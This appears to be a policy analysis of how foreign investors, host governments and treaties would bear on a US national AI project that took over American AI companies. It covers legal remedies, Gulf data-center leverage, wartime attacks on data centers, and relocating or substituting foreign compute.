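Payment can take much longer if the government says a friendly owner is a front for an enemy. In 1942 the US government seized almost all the shares of General Aniline and Film, an American company that made dyes and photographic film. The registered owner was Interhandel, a holding company in neutral Switzerland, but the government believed that IG Farben, the German chemical company, really controlled the shares.

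Interhandel sued in Washington in 1948, according to the *Settlement of Interhandel Case* (1964). The trial court dismissed the suit after Interhandel failed to produce bank records that Swiss law kept secret, but the Supreme Court revived it in 1958. By then Switzerland had asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, to declare that the United States must return the property. The ICJ found the application inadmissible in 1959 because Interhandel had not exhausted its remedies in American courts, according to the ICJ's *Interhandel (Switzerland v. United States of America)*.

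The dispute ended with a negotiated settlement and the sale of the company. Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed a settlement in 1961 to remove what he saw as an old irritation with the Swiss owners, according to JTA's *State Department Claims Initiative for Turning over German Assets*. Congress authorized the sale in 1962, before the courts had decided who owned the company. Under the settlement, Interhandel and the US government would equally split the proceeds from the disputed 89 percent of the seized shares. The government would keep the proceeds from the rest, and Interhandel would pay the government $23.9 million for taxes and other expenses.

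The government sold the stock in 1965 for more than $329 million, according to the U.S. Court of Claims' *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971). Interhandel never got the company back, but if the split applied to the whole sum, it kept roughly $120 million. In a war between the United States and China, a Gulf fund with hidden Chinese partners could face the same accusation and a similar wait, while the government used the shares.

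### Treaties with the investors' home countries

A 1953 treaty between the United States and Japan protects SoftBank. The *Japan Friendship Commerce And Navigation Treaty* (1953), as published by the Commerce Department's Enforcement and Compliance office, allows the United States to take Japanese property only for a public purpose and requires it to pay the full value promptly. The United States must also provide for the payment by the time it takes the property, so a project that seized property before asking Congress for the money could breach the treaty. The rule covers indirect interests, which would include an Ohio data center that SoftBank owned through American companies.

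The treaty also covers measures short of seizure. If the United States places companies under "public control", it must treat a company with a substantial Japanese interest no worse than an American-owned company in a similar situation. The treaty doesn't define "substantial", but a 13 percent stake in OpenAI might be enough. Japan could complain if a forced merger gave Anthropic's shareholders better terms than OpenAI's without good reason.

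The United States would probably invoke the treaty's exception for measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". In cases about similar treaties with Nicaragua and Iran, the ICJ ruled that the court could decide whether a measure was necessary. Even if the court accepted that national security required the takeover, the United States would have trouble showing that security also required it not to pay compensation. The United States can leave the treaty on one year's notice, as it left its treaty with Iran after an ICJ order in 2018. But leaving would not end a case that Japan had already filed.

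Singapore's GIC and Temasek have a more direct remedy, because the free trade agreement the United States and Singapore signed in 2003 lets investors take a government to arbitration without asking their own government to act. But the agreement's security exception covers whatever a government itself "considers necessary", so arbitrators would have little room to question the takeover. As of 2025, the United States had never lost a case brought by an investor under any of its trade or investment agreements.

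The Gulf's largest investors have much weaker treaty protection. The United States does not appear to have an investment treaty in force with the UAE, Qatar or Saudi Arabia. It has agreements with all three that set up regular trade talks, but these give investors no right to compensation. Under a 1933 agreement, the United States must treat Saudis' property in the country no worse than other foreigners' property, but the agreement provides no tribunal. Oman's free trade agreement with the United States does allow arbitration, so Oman's sovereign fund, which bought a small stake in xAI, may have a better claim than MGX.

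MGX could try to gain protection by investing through a subsidiary in a treaty country. But the treaty with Japan lets the United States deny most of its benefits to a company controlled by investors from a third country. The agreement with Singapore has a similar rule for companies without substantial business there.

### Could a court stop the takeover?

| Forum | Who could bring the claim | What it could do |
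|---|---|---|
| US district court | The company, or an investor whose own rights the order affected | Block an order that had no legal basis |
| Court of Federal Claims | The owner of what the government took | Award money |
| International Court of Justice | Japan, for SoftBank | Order the United States to stop or pay, with no practical means of enforcement |
| Arbitration under a free trade agreement | A Singaporean or Omani investor | Usually award money; it could not suspend the takeover |
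| Special arbitration, as with Norway | The investor's government, if Washington agreed | Whatever the two governments had agreed to let it decide |

A foreign investor would have the best chance of stopping a takeover by suing early in an American court, if the president acted without clear authority from Congress. American shareholders could sue on the same ground. Once Congress had authorized the takeover and provided for compensation, American judges would normally decide only the amount.

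The treaty with Japan would not change this, because American courts follow a later act of Congress when it clearly conflicts with an earlier treaty. They also do not automatically enforce the ICJ's judgments. In 2008 the Supreme Court let Texas execute a Mexican citizen even though the ICJ had ruled that his conviction needed review.

The UAE could not bring a case like Switzerland's without American consent. Switzerland relied on America's general acceptance of the ICJ's authority, which the United States withdrew in the 1980s.

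### A fund with 3 percent

Suppose an Abu Dhabi fund owns 3 percent of an American AI company worth $1 trillion, a stake of $30 billion. Under a new law, the president orders the company to give all its computing time to the national project for a year. The company would have earned $40 billion from its machines that year, but the government pays it $30 billion. Investors expect more orders like this, so the company's market value falls by 40 percent.

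The fund has lost $12 billion on paper, but it still owns the same shares with the same votes. An American court would probably find that the government had taken nothing from the fund, because the computing time belonged to the company. The claim for the missing $10 billion therefore belongs to the company too. American courts treat a company and its owners separately, even when the owners are wartime enemies of the United States. In 1928 the U.S. Supreme Court let an American company with enemy shareholders pursue a claim for property that the government had taken during the First World War.

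A more recent case shows how hard it is for shareholders to sue on their own behalf. In 2008 the government rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan and received almost 80 percent of its equity. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued over the loss in value of its stake. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, which had decided not to sue.

The fund could ask the AI company's board to sue, or try to sue on the company's behalf. The company might win more than the missing $10 billion if it lost customers for good. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and stopped serving its customers, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owner was owed compensation for lost customers as well as rent. But a board that supported the project might settle for little. Even if the company recovered the full $10 billion, the fund's 3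 percent share of that would be worth $300 million, one-fortieth of its loss.

International law similarly distinguishes between a company and its shareholders. In 1970 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not bring a claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that Spain had allegedly ruined, because the right to claim belonged to Canada. The AI company in this example is American, so that right belongs to the US government, which issued the order.

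A Singaporean fund with the same 3 percent could go to arbitration, because Singapore's trade agreement with the United States protects shares as investments, but it would probably still lose. In 2004 a tribunal under the North American Free Trade Agreement heard a claim from GAMI, an American investor with about 14 percent of a Mexican sugar company whose mills Mexico had seized. The tribunal agreed that a minority shareholder could bring such a claim, but rejected it partly because GAMI had not shown that the seizure destroyed the value of its shares. The Singaporean fund would have the same difficulty, because the shares in this example have kept 60 percent of their value.

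The fund would have a much better claim if the order affected its own rights, for example by canceling a contractual veto or barring only foreign shareholders from dividends. If the government took the shares, it would owe the fund their market value, which would be about $30 billion if the court ignored the drop in price caused by the takeover. A government that wanted to limit what it owed foreign investors would therefore do better to order computing time than to take the shares.

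### Withdrawing money and retaliating

An investor with a weak legal claim can still refuse to send more money. In 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Japan agreed to invest $550 billion as part of a trade deal. Much of this money is for projects other than AI, and some might never have arrived even without a takeover. But Abu Dhabi could suspend its next payment within days, while a claim in the Court of Federal Claims could take years.

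Governments can also retaliate against a company's assets on their own territory. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order letting it block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, because it feared that production and technology would leave Europe. China then banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended the order in November, although no court had ruled in favor of Nexperia's Chinese owner.

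The UAE could freeze the property of American companies in the same way, including Microsoft's AI chips. The lack of an investment treaty would hurt Microsoft there as it would MGX in the United States. But the UAE relies on Washington for chip licenses and much of its defense, and its funds own American assets that the president could freeze in return. Japan depends on the American military too. Either country would be much safer delaying a payment for a data center in Texas and blaming market conditions than seizing American property.

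## Could host governments refuse, and could the United States bring the compute home or do without it?

A host government could stop a national project from using a data center within minutes by cutting off its electricity. The UAE would probably hesitate to do this, because it depends on the United States for future chips and much of its defense. If it did so anyway, the United States couldn't quickly bring the machines home, since a new American data center takes about two years to open. Doing without them would be easier, unless the project had already taken most of the domestic compute that serves ordinary users.

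### What a host government can do

State-owned utilities supply Abu Dhabi's electricity, and state-controlled companies run the UAE's telephone and internet networks. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, attributes the UAE's speed in building data centers partly to officials' power to make utilities give AI projects priority. Officials could use the same power to make utilities serve a site last. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners who need residence permits, and the government could also decline to renew the permits of a site's American engineers.

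These steps would deny the United States a cluster without letting the UAE use it. To use the chips, local engineers would have to take over the building, replace the software that the American companies had locked or deleted, and find computing jobs to run. G42 is better prepared for this than most companies in its position, because it already runs a cloud business and another Abu Dhabi institution trains the Falcon AI models. It would still probably need weeks or months. It could then rent out the machines, though any customer with business in the United States would risk American penalties.

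A host could also refuse quietly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that governments find it easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has invested in their territory than with one that serves them from another continent. An official could raise the site's electricity price, demand a share of the computing time for local users, or find a fire-safety violation, which Washington would have trouble treating as a hostile act.

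The same study compares countries that host compute to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. It suggests that even a single-digit percentage of world supply could give a country influence if it could credibly take that share offline. The comparison somewhat overstates the hosts' power, because they have to keep buying chips, the best of which come from an American company, while an oil exporter can keep pumping for decades.

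### What the United States can do in return

American companies at a site can withdraw their models and software as quickly as the host can cut the power, but they can't switch off the hardware. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no remote kill switch, so an owner with its own software could keep running them.

Withholding spare parts would take years to have much effect. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would have failed per year. At that rate, G42 would lose about 9,000 of the first phase's 100,000 chips in a year and would still have about three-quarters of them after three years. The real losses would be smaller, since technicians can fix some of the faults.

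The threat to stop new deliveries is stronger, because a dispute over the first 200 megawatts would put the other 4.8 gigawatts of the planned campus at risk.

In the Gulf, the United States can also threaten to reduce its military protection. American troops use Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi, and the UAE buys much of its missile defense from American companies. But the base serves American purposes too, and a president could hardly leave the area undefended while American forces were there. A hint that interceptor deliveries might slow would be more believable than a threat to leave. The United States also protects Norway through NATO, but making that protection depend on a data center would damage the whole alliance.

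| Action | Who can take it | Time to take effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power or fiber links | Host | Minutes to days | Local users lose service too |
| Take over the building | Host | Days | The American software and models may be gone |
| Run other work or rent out the chips | Host and chip owner | Weeks to months | Customers risk American penalties |
| Delete models and close accounts | American companies | Minutes to days | The owner keeps the chips |
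| Reduce military protection | United States | Days to months | American forces in the region become less safe |
| Stop new chips | United States | Months | Installed chips keep running |
| Stop spare parts | United States | Years | Few chips fail each year; smugglers may supply parts |

A dispute between the United States and Turkey shows how long such a standoff can last. In February 1975 Congress stopped arms deliveries to Turkey, which had invaded Cyprus the year before. That July, Turkey took control of American installations on its territory and suspended their work, including the monitoring of Soviet missile tests. Although Turkey's armed forces relied on American weapons and parts, the installations did not reopen until 1978, after Congress agreed to end the embargo. Listening posts could resume much the same work after three years, but AI chips would have lost much of their value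 by then, since companies replace them every three to six years.

Each side's leverage also depends on when the dispute happens. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign mining or oil company gets good terms before it invests, because the host wants its money and skills. Once the mine or well is running, the company can't move it, so the host can demand more. American leverage over Abu Dhabi is similarly strong now because most of the chips haven't been delivered. It will weaken as they arrive, though it should recover when the chips age and the UAE wants new ones.

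### The war of 2026

So far, Iran has done more damage to American data centers in the Gulf than any host government has. On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted the power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. AWS was still reporting disrupted service in the region six months later.

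In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. The site's location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran attacked during the war, according to The Straits Times.

Emirati officials began to reconsider their plans soon after the first attacks. Besides spreading the later phases across the country, they have considered building some facilities underground and putting the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. These details come from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to final or what it would cost.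 The first phase is expected to go ahead at its current site, with some added protection.

Dispersal would make the compute harder to destroy in one attack but less useful for training. Several sites of a few hundred megawatts can serve users as well as one large site, but they are harder to use for a single training run. The campus may therefore be better suited to ordinary customers than to the main work of a national project.

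The war also gave hosts friendly to Washington a reason to refuse, which is the risk of attack. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Whether or not that was true, a cluster openly used for a US government AI project would be a more attractive target than one that served banks and universities. The Emirati government might therefore ask for the project to run elsewhere, even if it wanted the project to succeed.

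Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war could affect the Gulf's appeal to investors. Their financial model compares a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over 12 years. Before the war, a site in the UAE was worth about 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. A short war would delay construction by six months and raise insurance and building costs, making the UAE site worth 1.7 percent less than the US one. A prolonged war, with a one-year delay, would make it worth 7.8 percent less and put the UAE sixth of the ten countries.

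Even the second scenario may be too mild. It puts war insurance at 1 percent of the investment each year, but the study also cites an estimate of $5 million for $100 million of coverage after the fighting began. If that price was for a full year, it was five times the scenario's rate, though prices may have fallen since.

Brookings distinguishes physical danger from two political risks. The first is jurisdiction, which gives the host lawful power over the company on its soil. The second is dependency, which grows more slowly as American companies come to rely on sites they can't cheaply replace. The host can use that reliance in an unrelated dispute. Brookings cites Taiwan's chip factories as an example of where such dependency can lead, though it calls the analogy imperfect and doesn't expect data centers to become as concentrated. It warns that the United States might also take on new commitments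 to defend the sites. An agreement with the host can limit what the host does, but it can't guarantee a building's safety from a third country's drones.

The Brookings paper is a plan for nine months of research and doesn't estimate how likely any of these risks is. Its more useful suggestion is to ask which work can safely run in which country. Losing a site that trains a new model could set a project back by months, while losing a site that serves users might mean slow answers until their requests are rerouted.

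### Could the chips come home?

Moving the chips is a small part of the problem. The 100,000 GB300 chips planned for the first phase in Abu Dhabi would fill about 1,400 racks. At roughly 1.5 tonnes each, the racks would weigh about 2,100 tonnes, or some 20 loads for a large cargo plane. Packing and network equipment might raise that to 30 loads. Chips and other computer equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of a data center's initial cost, so the owner would leave behind the less valuable part.

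The racks would then need a building with power and liquid cooling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical time from project approval to first operation at 24 months in the United States and 22 in the UAE, before any war delays. Both figures are rough, so the two-month difference means little. They exclude early planning, land permits, and the year or so that a 100-megawatt site may need to reach full capacity. The American figure also assumes a state with favorable rules, such as Texas. Some projects go faster; OpenAI's site in Abilene powered up its first 147 megawatts in 13 months.

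The study's main finding is that delay costs more than almost anything else a government can influence. Each year of delay lowers the value of a 100-megawatt American site, worth about $10 billion, by roughly $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, about $440 million over the site's life.

Relocation would cost more than the $550 million because the chips from Abu Dhabi would age in a warehouse. In an ordinary delay, most of the chips have not yet arrived, so the company loses time but can often still install a recent model. The study estimates that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, leaving 200 megawatts of chips idle for two years would mean more than $9 billion in lost earnings. Two years could be a third to two-thirds of the chips' useful life.

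The project could put the chips planned for Abu Dhabi in an existing American building by removing older chips. A 200-megawatt hall might hold about 140,000 H100s, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and network. The same power would run the new chips, which total 253,000 H100e. After subtracting the H100s it removed, the project would gain only about 110,000 H100e. It would also have to refit any hall that lacked liquid cooling.

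Chips that have not yet left for the Gulf are much easier to keep at home. The full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would need about 2 million H100e, only 6 percent of what Epoch AI expects large American sites to add between September 2026 and January 2028. Redirecting the shipments would help the project if American companies have powered buildings but too few chips to fill them. If the companies are short of power instead, the extra chips would sit unused until more power is available.

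Power seems to be the tighter limit in at least some places. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that the company's biggest problem was power, not a surplus of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new data centers in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years to connect to the grid, and that the average wait for large transformers is more than two years. Gas turbines on site can save a year or more, but the largest now take two to three years to arrive. Abu Dhabi's main contribution to American AI may therefore be its electricity.

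Local opposition would make it harder to bring the compute home. American voters chose to limit data centers in 52 of 53 ballot measures through November 2026, according to Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*. A president with emergency powers could offer federal land and give the project priority for electrical transformers. Other American data centers would then wait longer for theirs, so the country as a whole would gain less than the project.

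### Quotas, promotion and a threatened tax

The United States has twice changed its policy on where American companies should put their chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which aimed to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule set no limits on chip sales to 18 close allies, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It capped sales to most other countries, including the UAE.

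The rule limited the share of its chips that a company could place abroad and also set absolute limits for each country, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An American cloud company with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allies combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. A trusted company from a country like the UAE could install up to about 320,000 H100e in a given country by the end of 2027.

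American companies as a group would easily have met the half-at-home requirement, since more than nine-tenths of large-scale compute outside China is in the United States. The limits on single countries would have mattered much more. G42 could probably have built the first phase in Abu Dhabi, at 253,000 H100e, but the full gigawatt would have been six times its allowance. If Oracle had owned the full gigawatt's chips instead, it would have needed about 29 million H100e worldwide to stay within the 7 percent limit, more than chip makers had sold in total by the end of 2025.

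The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Because this was only an announcement, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule, according to Pillsbury. Commerce later drafted a regulation that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

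The Trump administration instead promoted exports. Within days of dropping the rule, it announced the deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and in July 2025 the president ordered a program to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, data centers, models and software abroad. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, supports this approach on the condition that the United States and its closest allies keep the training of the most advanced models and supply partners with "subfrontier" compute, meaning less than the leading companies need for that training. A gigawatt of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi is hard to call subfrontier, but Egan favors continuing the Gulf partnerships under safeguards that prevent those countries from overtaking the United States.

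On 20 November 2026 President Trump appeared to reverse course, telling reporters that the United States would not allow companies to build data centers in other countries, then that they could but would pay "a tremendous tax". He said this was because China would otherwise "take all of them" (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said he had not yet told his officials.

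Trump's only example was a project in Finland. Two months earlier, he had publicly urged Google to reconsider its plans there and complained that the company found American permits too difficult, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). Google had announced a €13 billion investment across four Finnish sites, according to Stan's *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (2026).

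As of early December, no order or bill seems to have followed. The White House's summary of the press conference repeated the remarks, but its releases that day contained no policy. Bragg notes that Congress has the power to tax. Trump didn't say whether he would ask for a law or rely on powers he already has. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), so he would need their support to pass a bill in the new year.

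The threat can affect decisions even if it is never carried out. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes it as a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned data centers in the Gulf. The threat matters more in Finland because companies can generally ship chips there without an export license, while the US government can already block shipments to the UAE by refusing one.

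A tax could also work against a national project. If it applied to American companies that own data centers abroad but not to those that rent, Google could avoid it by letting a Finnish company build the site and leasing the computing time. The machines would still be in Finland, but the US government could no longer give orders to their owner. The Abu Dhabi cluster might escape the tax too, since an Emirati company is building it. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an advantage.

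### Serving users from abroad

A project could get much of the benefit of foreign machines without running any of its own work on them. AI companies use compute for training, research experiments and serving users. If a foreign site served more of the users, chips at home would be free for training and research. The change would take perhaps days or weeks, mostly to prepare the site to handle the traffic. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it to Abu Dhabi in under 15 minutes.

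Sending a question from Ohio to Abu Dhabi and back might add a fifth of a second. That delay matters for controlling a robot or translating live speech, but users would barely notice it when a written answer takes several seconds.

The large AI sites that Epoch AI assigns to OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta should have about 26 million H100e in January 2028, including 2 million in Abu Dhabi. Suppose the companies use 20 percent for training (about 5 million H100e), 30 percent for research (8 million) and 50 percent for serving users (13 million). If Abu Dhabi only served users, it would handle about 15 percent of user demand, and all the training and research could stay in the United States.

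The split between training and running models is a guess, because Brookings found little reliable data on how companies divide their compute. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI's energy use has moved decisively from training to running models, and a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that running models will use more energy than training from 2027. But the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear. The argument for substitution doesn't depend much on which view is right, because even if serving users took only 30 percent of the 26 million, it would still need almost four times as much compute as Abu Dhabi could offer.

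The amount of compute the project takes from users matters more. The table compares the split above with a crash project that takes 20 million H100e for training and research.

| Case (millions of H100e) | Training and research | Users served from the US | Users served from Abu Dhabi | Total for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half for users | 13 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Half for users, Abu Dhabi lost | 13 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
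| Crash project | 20 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Crash project, Abu Dhabi lost | 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Losing the compute in Abu Dhabi cuts service to users by 15 percent in the ordinary case and by a third in the crash project. The project does not have to give up any training or research in either case. The companies could ration use, raise prices or send more questions to smaller models, as they already do when demand is high.

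Losing the Abu Dhabi site would be harder for OpenAI alone than for a merged project, which would spread the loss over all the companies' machines. The site would provide 8 to 20 percent of OpenAI's compute. If half of OpenAI's compute served users, and the whole site was used for that, the site would carry 16 to 40 percent of the work of serving them.

Some work can't be moved to another country. Hospitals, banks and government agencies may have to keep their data in a particular country, and the US government would not want its own classified work in the Gulf. The project would also want to keep its strongest models at home because of the risk of theft, so data centers in Abu Dhabi would serve older or smaller ones.

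The distinction between research and serving users is also becoming less clear. Much AI research now consists of running models that write code and carry out experiments. Brookings puts this work in the same sensitive category as training, even though it uses the machines in much the same way as answering customers does. As this work grows, a smaller share of total compute may be suitable for a foreign site. But the share suitable for Abu Dhabi would have to fall below 8 percent before any of the compute there went unused.

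### What if someone else uses the compute, or cuts it off?

If a US project did without the foreign machines, someone else could use them. The gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, once finished, could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days if it ran as a single cluster at 35 percent of peak speed. That is roughly 250 times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. The first phase alone could perform about 30 times the GPT-4 figure. If the UAE spreads the later buildings across the country, no single site would reach the full total, though a determined developer might still link several sites.

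To compete with the combined American companies, the UAE would need good enough researchers, training methods and data as well as chips, and its own models have been well behind theirs. The danger of a rival would be greater if the consolidation drove leading researchers abroad, as jhallard expects government pressure to do. Abu Dhabi could offer them money and a large cluster on the day they arrived. It could also rent machines to a Chinese company, but it would risk losing its American chip supply.

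Some future computing capacity might not involve any American party. France and the UAE are planning a joint data center venture worth more than $30 billion, backed by MGX, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They warn that middle powers may form their own coalition if the United States doesn't lead one. A consolidation that gave allied customers low priority would give those countries another reason to form one.

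Serving users from abroad also makes a cutoff by the host more painful. In the crash project above, Abu Dhabi supplies a third of the compute left for the public. An Emirati government that disliked an American decision could interrupt service for millions of people without interrupting the project, and American voters and businesses would then put pressure on Washington. The project could replace the lost service by giving up 2 million of its 20 million H100e. Research jobs can stop and restart, so the switch might take only days, but the host would be most likely to cut off the site in a crisis, when Washington would least want to slow the project.

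The United States can reduce both dangers by keeping American tenants in the foreign sites. Renting a gigawatt would cost about $24 billion a year at the prices in the Carnegie model, and most of that would pay for useful work. Chips serving American customers aren't available to a rival. This works only while the host honors the lease, so the project would still need enough spare capacity at home to serve the most important users if the host broke it.
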